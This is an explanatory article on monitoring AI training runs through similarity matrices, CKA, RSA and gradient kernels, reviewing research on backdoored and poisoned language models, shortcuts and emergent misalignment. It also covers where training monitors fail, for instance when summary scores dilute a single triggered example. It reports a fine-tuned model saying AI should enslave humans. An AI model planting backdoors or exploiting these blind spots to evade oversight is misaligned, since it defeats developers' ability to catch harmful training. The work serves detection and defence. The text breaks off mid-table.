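# Monitoring AI training through changes in how a model relates examples to one another

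## What a training monitor measures and what it should catch

Training monitoring means measuring a machine-learning model while it learns, so that the people training it can notice a harmful change and intervene before anyone uses the model. They usually measure the model's error on its training data and its scores on tests. They can also record, at intervals, which examples the model treats as similar and track how that pattern changes. The case for this approach rests on the claim, which needs testing, that some harmful changes alter the relations between examples while the overall error and the model's parameters look normal.

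### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that change during training. The training program feeds the network a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. Each update is a step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. As the network processes an example, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers called activations. If two examples produce nearly the same activations at some layer, the layers after it will handle them in nearly the same way.

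Developers usually pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, which gives it general abilities, and then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Many fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. This technique freezes the pretrained weights, trains pairs of small matrices, and adds the product of each pair to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the technique cut trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. This is convenient for monitoring because all of fine-tuning's changes to the weights fit in a small file.

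A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of training. Anyone with the files from a run can later load its checkpoints and measure the model at each of those moments. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, for example, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) evaluated checkpoints ten steps apart to find out when bad behaviour began.

### The similarity matrix and the probe set

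Suppose a model has learned to tell cows from camels on varied photographs. Its developer now fine-tunes it on a new collection in which almost every cow stands on grass and almost every camel on sand. The developer keeps four other photographs aside and measures, before and after the fine-tuning, how alike the model's activations are for each pair, on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

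| | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 → 1 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 0.9 → 0.3 | 1 → 1 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.9 |
| Camel on grass | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 1 → 1 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Camel on sand | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 1 → 1 |

A table of this kind, with one row and one column per example, is called a similarity matrix. The model groups the photographs by animal before the fine-tuning and by background afterwards. This change rearranges the entries without changing their values, so the average similarity between different photographs stays at 0.47. Accuracy on the new collection need not fall either, because grass predicts "cow" there almost perfectly.

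The four photographs are the probe set, the fixed list of examples on which a monitor measures the model at every checkpoint. The list has to stay fixed because otherwise a change in the matrix might come from the examples instead of the model. It also has to contain the right examples. If the developer had kept only a cow on grass and a camel on sand, the only informative entry in the matrix would have been 0.2 at both checkpoints, and the developer would have missed the change.

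Real probe sets are larger. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used 750 held-out items, which make 280,875 distinct pairs, to track models during training on virtue and vice. It used a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two tables of pairwise similarities, here the model's and those of human judges. The researchers measured a baseline at step 0 and averaged the result across layers. In one arm, they chose checkpoints by another criterion and only logged the similarity score, which is how a monitor would use it.

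Similarity matrices also change a lot during healthy training. Filus and Żarski (2026), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, trained six image-recognition networks for 400 epochs and tracked how each network related its classes. After five epochs, the matrix for one network, ResNet18, already had two clear blocks, one for animals and one for artifacts. The blocks were only faint in SwinV2, a network of a different design, but by epoch 200 the two matrices looked almost the same. Agreement with a dictionary-based measure of meaning rose fastest in roughly the first 25 epochs, while accuracy and loss kept improving markedly for 50 to 100. Four of the networks ended with nearly equal accuracy but differed in that agreement, which shows that accuracy does not determine the similarity structure. These matrices compare whole classes, using the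 last layer's weights or the network's confusions, so they are coarser than a matrix of single examples. Still, they show that drift, meaning any change in a model's internal measurements between checkpoints, is not by itself a sign of harm.

### Relational, weight-space and loss-based signals

A relational signal is any measurement built from pairwise comparisons between examples. A weight-space signal comes from the parameters or from their change, and a loss-based signal comes from the training error, in total or per example. They place quite different demands on whoever runs the monitor:

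| Signal | What the monitor records at a checkpoint | Access it needs | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The similarity of each pair in the probe set, from activations, gradients or losses that move together | Weights that one can load and run, with a view of the internals | A probe set, plus desired outputs where the method uses losses or their gradients |
| Weight-space | The size or main directions of the change in the weights | The saved weights and the starting weights | No examples, though some methods need reference runs |
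| Loss-based | The average loss, or one loss per example | The training log, or a model that one can run | Examples with their desired outputs |

A signal is relational if it compares examples with one another, whatever it is computed from. The angle between two examples' gradients is therefore relational, but the length of one example's gradient is not. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a relational signal when it tests whether gradients from training examples of insecure code align with gradients from the harmful outputs of the resulting models.

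Relational signals depend on the probe set, and this weakness is most serious for threats that nobody has seen yet. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) demonstrated the problem in *Watch the Weights*, using a language model with a secret trigger phrase. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when the data included 10. A developer who does not know the trigger will normally have no triggered prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore analyzed the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, whose main directions they could extract without any training data.

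Weight-space signals have their own requirements, however. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an unknown fine-tuned checkpoint by where its weight change lies between two reference points. One is the average change from runs that trained the model to comply with harmful requests, and the other comes from runs on refusals and ordinary tasks. The audit needs no prompts or knowledge of the checkpoint's training data, but someone must first do the reference runs from the same base model and know which kind of harm to train into them. Four to eight runs per training objective worked nearly as well as the full sixteen.

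Loss is the signal that takes the least extra computation to monitor, because training already computes it. The average loss is the crudest signal, since a few examples hardly affect it. Per-example losses carry more information, and some defences already use them. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes one called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which picks out suspicious examples by their loss during training and then reverses what the model learned from them.

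### Backdoors, shortcuts and shifts in values

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text containing a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the loss on those documents fell by five units, the average loss would fall by 0.000008, too little to distinguish from noise. Ordinary tests can also miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

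The cows and camels example illustrates a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in data where the two no longer occur together. An unbalanced set of photographs can produce one without any attacker, and the model scores well until it is tested on a cow on a beach. A monitor has a better chance of catching this than a backdoor, because a developer who suspects the background can add cows on sand to the probe set. A developer who has not thought of the background is in much the same position as one who does not know a backdoor's trigger, because neither knows which examples to add.

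The hardest change to define is a shift in values that spreads beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters, and that researchers still disagree about why. A probe set made only of coding tasks would not cover this behaviour.

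### Filtering data, judging a finished model, raising an alarm

Work on detecting such changes mixes three tasks that need different evidence. One is finding the bad examples in a training set. The person doing this has access to the data and produces a list of examples to remove. *GradSentry* (2026), itself a filter for this task, notes that existing filters commonly compare examples with one another in a high-dimensional space. They therefore depend on the amount of data and have trouble when clean examples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. These filters may use a relational signal, but a filter's success does not show that the same signal would reveal a change during training.

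An auditor judging a finished model may have no training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that the auditor has the weights but that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. The auditor judges one model and does not need earlier checkpoints. Most of the method of Bao and colleagues fits this setting, since their main experiments score one checkpoint per run.

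A training monitor's task is to raise an alarm during a run. Unlike an auditor, it has all the checkpoints up to the present, but it must decide before the outcome is known. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), researchers disturbed the training of an image encoder and tracked an indicator computed from its activations. When they removed a moving average from the training procedure, the indicator jumped within a single batch, while the loss fluctuated too much to interpret. The indicator also moved when they used batches of 32 images instead of 256, which the paper classes as a non-catastrophic change. A fast indicator is of little use if harmless changes also trigger it. Alarms can use weight-space signals as well. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method, POTS, that periodically fine-tunes checkpoints on clean data and looks for backdoors in how the weights drift. According to the paper, POTS treats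 early poisoning as normal and misses backdoors that enter after the initial training.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training and 33% during it. Fewer than 33% raise an alarm during training, because that category includes any defence in which the defender controls the training procedure and can change it to resist backdoors. Other detectors monitor a model already in use. In *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026), a small clean model proposes the next pieces of text and the large model accepts or rejects them. A change in the acceptance rate is the sign that a trigger has set off a backdoor.

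### Error rates

Suppose a monitor examines 10 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones. It misses 2 of the harmful runs, a false negative rate of 20%, and flags 5 of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Of its 13 alarms, 8 are genuine. That proportion depends on how common harmful runs are. If only 10 runs in 10,000 were harmful, the same monitor would still catch 8 of them, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms.

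Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Suppose three harmful runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.35 catches every harmful run but also flags one harmless run. Raising it to 0.65 removes that false alarm but misses one harmful run. The AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Here the harmful run scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5, and lower values mean that the ranking is wrong more often than right. When Bao and colleagues tried their original method on backdoored checkpoints, its AUROC was 0.23 because its references contained no backdoored runs. A high AUROC does not identify a usable threshold, and a monitor that has one can still have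 a poor false negative rate at the strict threshold that rare harms require.

Error rates from different tasks also count different things. Zhong and Raghunathan report a false positive rate below 1% on harmless inputs to a finished model. The AUROC of Bao and colleagues measures how well checkpoints are ranked, and a data filter's error rate counts training examples. A monitor that tests every checkpoint has many chances to be wrong in a single run. At a false positive rate of 1% per checkpoint, a harmless run with 100 checkpoints would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, but measuring it requires a test on whole runs.

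## Comparing examples by their activations

The simplest way to get similarities like those in the table of cows and camels is to run every example in the probe set through the network, record the activations at one layer, and compare them pair by pair. This requires no labels or gradients. Researchers usually then reduce two such tables, for example from two checkpoints, to a single score. Two common scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the correlation used in representational similarity analysis (RSA). Both can stay high even when a single example moves from resembling one group to resembling another.

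### Gram matrices and distance tables

Let X be the matrix of one layer's activations, with one row per example and one column per neuron. For 750 examples and a layer of 4,096 neurons, X is 750 × 4,096. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ is a 750 × 750 matrix of similarities between examples. Its entry for examples i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors, computed by multiplying the two activations of each neuron and adding the results. The dot product is large when two long vectors point in the same direction, and zero when they are at right angles. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one example's vector.

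Activations can share a large component that doesn't depend on the example, which would make any two Gram matrices look alike. Centering removes this component by subtracting each neuron's average over the probe set from its activations. The same operation on the Gram matrix is K̄ = HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, n is the number of examples, and 11ᵀ is the n × n matrix of ones. Every row of K̄ sums to zero.

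RSA comes from brain research and starts from distances. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a table of distances between the response patterns that a set of stimuli produces in a brain region or a computer model. The table shows which distinctions the system emphasizes. Common choices are the Euclidean distance between two lists of activations and 1 minus their Pearson correlation. Centering a table of squared Euclidean distances gives exactly −2 times the centered Gram matrix, so the choice between dot products and distances can matter less than it seems.

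### One score for two tables

If K̄ and L̄ are the centered Gram matrices of two checkpoints, linear CKA is

CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of K̄'s squared entries. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when one table is a multiple of the other.

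Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. "Linear" means that the table contains plain dot products. They also tried a version in which similarity fades with distance, and it gave similar results in most of their experiments. For linear CKA there is an equivalent formula that skips the Gram matrices:

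CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are the centered activations at the two checkpoints. This takes less computation when the layer has fewer neurons than the probe set has examples.

The RSA score is the correlation between the entries below the diagonal of one distance table and the matching entries of the other. Some researchers use the Pearson correlation, and others use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

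Some changes to a network leave these scores exactly as they were:

| Change to all activations in a layer | Linear CKA | RSA, Euclidean distances | RSA, 1 minus Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering the neurons | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating the activations | Same | Same | Can change |
| Multiplying by one positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding the same list to every example | Same | Same | Can change, unless one centers first |
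| Stretching some directions more than others | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Papers disagree about whether rotating the activations affects RSA. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, use Pearson correlation and describe RSA as unaffected by rotation. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe it as sensitive to rotation. The second description is right for Pearson correlation. For instance, two examples with activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a correlation of −1, because one list falls where the other rises. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.7, 2.1) and (−0.7, 2.1). Both lists now rise, so the correlation is +1, although the distance between the examples has not changed.

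A monitor should not raise an alarm when activations rotate, because the next layer can undo the rotation with a matching change in its weights. The next layer could also undo a stretch, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear change is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as the probe set has examples. Such a score is then the same for any activations whose rows are linearly independent, so with 750 examples and 4,096 neurons, it would be the same whatever the training did. This limitation affects canonical correlation analysis, an older method, but not CKA.

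### Comparing the table with a hypothesis

In RSA against a hypothesis, one table comes from a network and the researcher builds the other from labels or another known attribute. The distance in the second table is usually 0 for two examples that share the attribute and 1 for two that do not. The correlation between the tables then measures how much the model organizes its examples by that attribute.

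The model could group the four photographs of cows and camels by animal or by background. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives a distance. Before fine-tuning, the model's distances correlate at 0.99 with the table for grouping by animal and at −0.38 with the table for grouping by background. After fine-tuning, the correlations are −0.38 for animal and 0.99 for background. From a drop in CKA, the developer would have learned only that something had changed, while these correlations also show that the model now groups the photographs by background. The developer has to think of the background as a possible grouping before running this test.

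### One image that changes sides

Suppose that two images of class A have activations (1, 0) and two images of class B have activations (0, 1). Further training moves one of the B images, which carries a trigger, to (1, 0). The Gram matrix changes as follows:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 (trigger) | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| A2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| B1 (trigger) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
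| B2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

After centering, the first matrix has 0.5 for each pair within a class and −0.5 for each pair across classes, so its norm is 2. The second has 0.125 for each pair among the three images that are now grouped together, −0.375 between each of them and B2, and 1.125 for B2 with itself, so its norm is 1.5. The products of their corresponding entries add up to 1, so CKA between the two checkpoints is 1 / (2 × 1.5) = 1/3. The RSA correlation is 0, so a developer using either measure would notice the change.

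Now suppose there are 50 images of each class and one B image moves as before. CKA and the RSA correlation are both about 0.96. In general, with n images split evenly and one of them moved, CKA is (n − 2)/(n + 2), which for 1,000 images is 0.996. In the 100-image example, the moved image's relations to the others have changed just as much as before, with 99 of the 100 entries in its row of the Gram matrix flipping between 0 and 1. The score is high because those entries and the matching entries in its column make up only about 2% of the matrix.

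A single summary number can therefore miss a change that is obvious in the matrix. A simple fix is to compute the cosine separately for each row of the centered matrices. In the example with 100 images, the moved image scores −0.98 and every other image scores 0.98. This identifies the moved image but does not show that the move was harmful. A B image that the model had wrongly placed among the A images would produce the same result when the model corrected the error. This method can also find the triggered image only if it is in the probe set.

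### Similarity through real training runs

Whether a score is suspicious depends on how much these tables change in ordinary training. Researchers have tracked such changes for some years, and *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) used CKA to do so. More recent work suggests that a broad structure forms early, followed by long periods of finer adjustment.

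In their study of six vision networks, Filus and Żarski found three phases. First, each class moved closer to the classes most like it. This similarity peaked at about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in transformers, the design behind most language models. Then the networks pushed these similar classes apart again. In the last phase, the similarities were fairly stable. Agreement with the dictionary-based measure of meaning also dipped slightly after its peak, with visible bumps, while the networks were still improving. A monitor that treated every reversal as a warning would therefore have raised false alarms in healthy runs. Computing the measures took little time, about 0.3% of an epoch for a small network. However, the tables compared whole classes, so they could not have shown a single image shifting from one class to another.

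Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, applied RSA against a hypothesis to 153 checkpoints of the language model Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They used words as examples and compared their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the model processes it further. Some reference tables came from human ratings of how similar two words are. Others assigned distance 0 to words with the same part of speech or in the same class of verbs. As a control, they built a table from random classes of the same sizes as the verb classes. Correlations with meaning and grammar peaked after about 15% of training.

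The embeddings nevertheless kept changing rapidly. Many of the words that changed most in the remaining 85% of training were rare, often technical words that moved closer to their own inflected forms. None of the tables for meaning or grammar measured this, so a monitor that tracked only correlations with those tables would have recorded a plateau. Papadimitriou and Prince also correlated each checkpoint's table with that of the finished model, and found that frequent words settled sooner than rare ones. The finished model does not exist during a run, so a monitor has to compare each checkpoint with the start, the previous checkpoint or an earlier run.

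Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found a similar early plateau in a small artificial setting. Park trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the angle between them. The models saw only the answers and code names for the cities, never the coordinates, but a simple linear formula could recover the coordinates from the activations. This internal map of the cities was essentially fixed after roughly the first 15% of training, while the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising. Park established this with the linear formula and with plots, and used CKA only to compare separately trained models. Those comparisons also give a reason for caution about CKA, because it varied substantially between models trained on the same task with different random seeds.

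Park then fine-tuned a model on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the fine-tuning data included distance questions, the model tended to place the new cities outside its existing map, and the linear formula's errors in locating them were nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning without distance questions. The formula still located the old cities well, so someone using a probe set of only old cities could easily have missed the problem.

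If broad structure usually settles this early, a large reorganization late in training or during fine-tuning should be easier to spot, because the structure would otherwise be changing little. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the stability is known only for the structure that the researchers chose to measure, and none of these runs contained a harmful change.

### What CKA misses and what it exaggerates

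In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random starting weights and found that CKA matched each layer in one network with its counterpart in another, which older methods failed to do. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt objected that popular measures disagreed even about whether such networks learn similar representations. They proposed judging a measure by whether it tracks differences in what networks do.

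One of the tests compared networks that differed only in their training seed, and measured their accuracy on photographs with sixteen kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. The rank correlation between CKA and the differences in accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.16, depending on the damage. Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, did no better. Two networks can therefore respond differently to unusual inputs without a corresponding difference in CKA. This matters for detecting backdoors and shortcuts, because they affect behaviour on inputs that ordinary data lacks.

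CKA can also change sharply when a model's behavior does not. Murphy and colleagues summarize work from 2022 and 2023 in which shifting a subset of the examples changed CKA greatly, and in which researchers raised or lowered the score at will without changing how the network functioned. In the 100-image example, moving just one B image further out on its own side, from (0, 1) to (0, 11), lowers CKA to 0.43, although a classifier that picks the larger of the two numbers still labels every image correctly. The image that crossed to the wrong class lowered CKA only to 0.96, so an alarm that fired below 0.9 would miss that error but flag the harmless move.

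This is because products of large entries dominate the sum in the formula, so CKA mostly reflects the directions along which activations vary most. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports this effect in comparisons between brains and models. CKA gave higher scores than RSA in a high-level visual region and lower scores in early visual areas, where the structure is finer, though the two measures still correlated at 0.91 across regions. CKA disagreed more sharply with other measures in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), which compared how the language model DeepSeek-V3 processes English sentences and their Italian translations. In one of three set-ups, which joined the activations of the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) into one long list, CKA was very high in the first layers,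 but two other measures contradicted it.

Local measures, which focus on each example's nearest neighbours, can also miss a single stray example. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of examples that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both sets of activations. The image that moved from B to A has no neighbours in common between the two checkpoints, so it would drop out of the calculation and the score would stay near 1. A measure that counts how many neighbours each example has kept, such as Jaccard similarity, would give that image a zero, but averaging over the examples would again dilute its effect.

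### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tests 24 such measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, language and graphs (sets of linked items). Nobody knows how similar two networks truly are, so ReSi uses six substitutes for a right answer.

Two of the tests are based on the networks' behaviour. The researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and checked whether networks with less similar activations also differed more in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three other tests are based on how the networks were trained. The researchers trained networks in groups of five, and varied between groups how random the labels were, how much artificial variation the inputs had, or how reliable the shortcuts were. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more alike than two from different groups. The last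 test compares layers within a network, on the assumption that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones.

No measure did well on every test. Overall, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while RSA did not stand out. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a close relative, distance correlation, for language models, and Jaccard similarity for vision. Even for language, CKA's results were mixed. On film reviews, with an older language model called BERT, it tracked differences in individual outputs moderately well (a correlation of 0.48) but not differences in accuracy (−0.06). This distinction is useful for monitoring because two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular inputs.

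Apart from the comparison of layers, ReSi's tests use only a network's last hidden layer. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, asked whether several layers together would do better. Their method, AD-CKA, converts each layer's similarity matrix into the step probabilities of a random walk from example to example. It multiplies these tables across layers and then applies CKA to the products from two networks. The correlations below are with the differences that each measure should track, and higher is better:

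| | CKA | RSA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.43 |
| BERT, individual outputs | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| SmolLM2 (a larger language model), accuracy | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| SmolLM2, individual outputs | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 (vision), accuracy | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| VGG19 (vision), accuracy | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.10 |

Combining layers helped in four of the six cases and hurt in two. Layers spread through the whole network worked best for accuracy and the deepest ones for individual outputs, so someone monitoring for an unknown problem would not know which to choose. Khandait and Gerken also repeated the hardest test from Ding and colleagues, which concerns accuracy on unusual language tasks. On antonyms, AD-CKA raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.41, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

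RSA did better in a study by Wu and colleagues, who used a different criterion. They took 35 vision models and compared how well different measures separate families that differ in design or training method. RSA did best, with linear CKA just behind. For both, average similarity was almost four standard deviations higher within families than between them. But a convolutional network and a transformer differ far more than two neighbouring checkpoints of one run. ReSi's comparisons of networks that differ only in their seed are probably closer to the comparisons a monitor makes, and the correlations there are mostly modest. Neither test involves successive checkpoints of a run that goes wrong.

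### Few examples, many neurons

The standard formula for CKA also gives high scores to unrelated activations when there are few examples and many neurons, though this flaw is fairly easy to repair. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for the expected score with random activations, P / (P + N + 1), where P is the number of neurons in each layer and N is the number of examples in the probe set. For 4,096 neurons this is about 0.95 with 200 examples, 0.85 with 750 and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions than there are neurons, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, but it is still a practical concern. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that REEF, a method for checking whether one language model derives from another, uses only 200 examples.

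The diagonal of the Gram matrix can give two unrelated networks a high CKA score. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so the off-diagonal entries are small compared with the squared lengths on the diagonal. Two unrelated matrices then match because both are mostly diagonal, which reflects only that every example resembles itself in any network.

Debiased CKA leaves out these self-comparisons and adjusts the centering to match. Its scores can fall slightly below zero. Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. The standard score rose with the number of columns, while the debiased score correctly indicated no similarity. They also shuffled brain recordings so that the recordings no longer matched the images people had seen. For one type of recording, the standard score was the same before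 and after shuffling. The debiased score for shuffled data was zero.

That shuffle takes little compute and can be used to check any monitor. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied it to debiased CKA with 25,000 examples and got scores of at most 0.00054. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses scores on shuffled data to estimate how much similarity chance alone would produce, then corrects for it. The results closely match debiased CKA, and the procedure also works for measures that have no debiasing formula.

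A developer who records only some neurons to save storage can get the opposite error. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a score that corrects only for the number of examples will then be too low on average. The size of the error depends on how many directions the activations effectively vary along. If that number is 100 and the developer records 100 neurons from each network, the paper's approximation gives a score of about 0.5 for two networks that match perfectly.

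Adding examples reduces the first bias and makes the score steadier. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable on random subsets of 10,000 images. A version that emphasizes close neighbours still varied slightly more than linear CKA with 30,000 images, because it depends more on the particular images. However, a larger probe set also reduces the effect of rare events on the score. If one of 10,000 images in two equal classes moves to the other class, CKA is still 0.9996. Debiasing does not help, because the score accurately reflects that almost nothing in the table has changed. To catch such an event, the monitor has to keep a score for each example.

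## Comparing examples by their gradients

Gradients, unlike activations, directly show how training on one example will change the model's answer to another, which is how a bad training example does harm beyond itself. The gradient of a model's output on an example lists how fast that output would change with each weight, so two examples with similar gradients rely on the same weights in the same way.

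### The gradient kernel

Take a model with one output, such as a score for "cow", and a probe set of n examples. Let J be the matrix whose row i is the gradient of the output on example i, with one column per weight. The gradient kernel is the n × n similarity matrix

K = J Jᵀ

Entry Kᵢⱼ of the table K is the dot product of the gradients for examples i and j. The table is usually called the neural tangent kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the name. Researchers add the word "empirical" when they compute the table on an actual network instead of an idealized one.

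A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the model's output on the other. If a small step raises the output on example i by adding a multiple of i's gradient to the weights, the output on example j changes by the same multiple of Kᵢⱼ. The output on j does not change if the entry is zero, and it falls if the entry is negative. In the cow and camel example, a large entry for the cow on grass and the camel on grass would mean that training the model to call the first photograph a cow also raises the "cow" score of the second.

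The kernel is closely related to the Gram matrix of activations. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, works out the kernel separately for each layer's weights. In the simplest case, each entry is the dot product of the two examples' activations entering the layer, multiplied by a factor that measures how similarly the rest of the network responds to changes in that layer for the two examples. For the last layer, this factor is the same for every pair, so the kernel is just the Gram matrix. Any information that output gradients add to activations must therefore come from earlier layers.

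### Gradients of the loss and TracIn

Many methods use gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the output. With squared error, the loss gradient for example i is its output gradient multiplied by its error rᵢ, so the dot product of two examples' loss gradients is rᵢrⱼKᵢⱼ. This product falls to zero once the model answers either example correctly, even if the two examples still depend on the same weights. If a monitor used loss gradients, its table would therefore change simply because the model is learning.

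The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, designed to measure how much a training example z contributed to the model's performance on another example z′. A training step on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(z) is the loss gradient. The loss on z′ then falls by about η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′). The practical version adds up these amounts over saved checkpoints:

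TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ stands for the weights at checkpoint i. A positive score means training on z helped with z′, and a negative score means it hurt. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the single-step estimates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

Pruthi and colleagues then used TracIn to look for wrong labels. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and changed 10% of the training labels to the wrong class that a trained model gave the highest probability. After training on this data, they ranked the examples by self-influence, which is an example's TracIn score with itself. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods. But self-influence depends only on the length of one example's gradient, so this result doesn't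 show that comparing examples with one another works. The result also comes from filtering a dataset after training.

In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) compared examples and found that similarity between their activations near the end of the network identified wrong labels better than gradient methods, including TracIn. They suggest that a trained model has memorized the wrong labels, which shrinks those examples' contribution to the gradient. If so, gradient methods might work better earlier in training, when a monitor would use them.

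### How the kernel sets the slope of the loss curve

Let r be the list of errors, each of which is the model's output minus the desired output, and let the loss be L = ½ Σ rᵢ². Suppose the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous, and choose the unit of time so that the learning rate is 1. The weights w move against the gradient of the loss:

dw/dt = −Jᵀr

Multiplying by J gives the change in the outputs. The desired outputs are constant, so the errors change at the same rate:

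dr/dt = −J Jᵀ r = −K r

By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

dL/dt = rᵀ (dr/dt) = −rᵀ K r

Jacot and colleagues give a general version for other losses, which replaces the error with the derivative of the loss with respect to each output.

The formula for dL/dt reduces the whole kernel to one number, so very different kernels can produce the same slope. Suppose there are two examples and both errors are 1:

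| | Coupled examples | Uncoupled examples |
|---|---|---|
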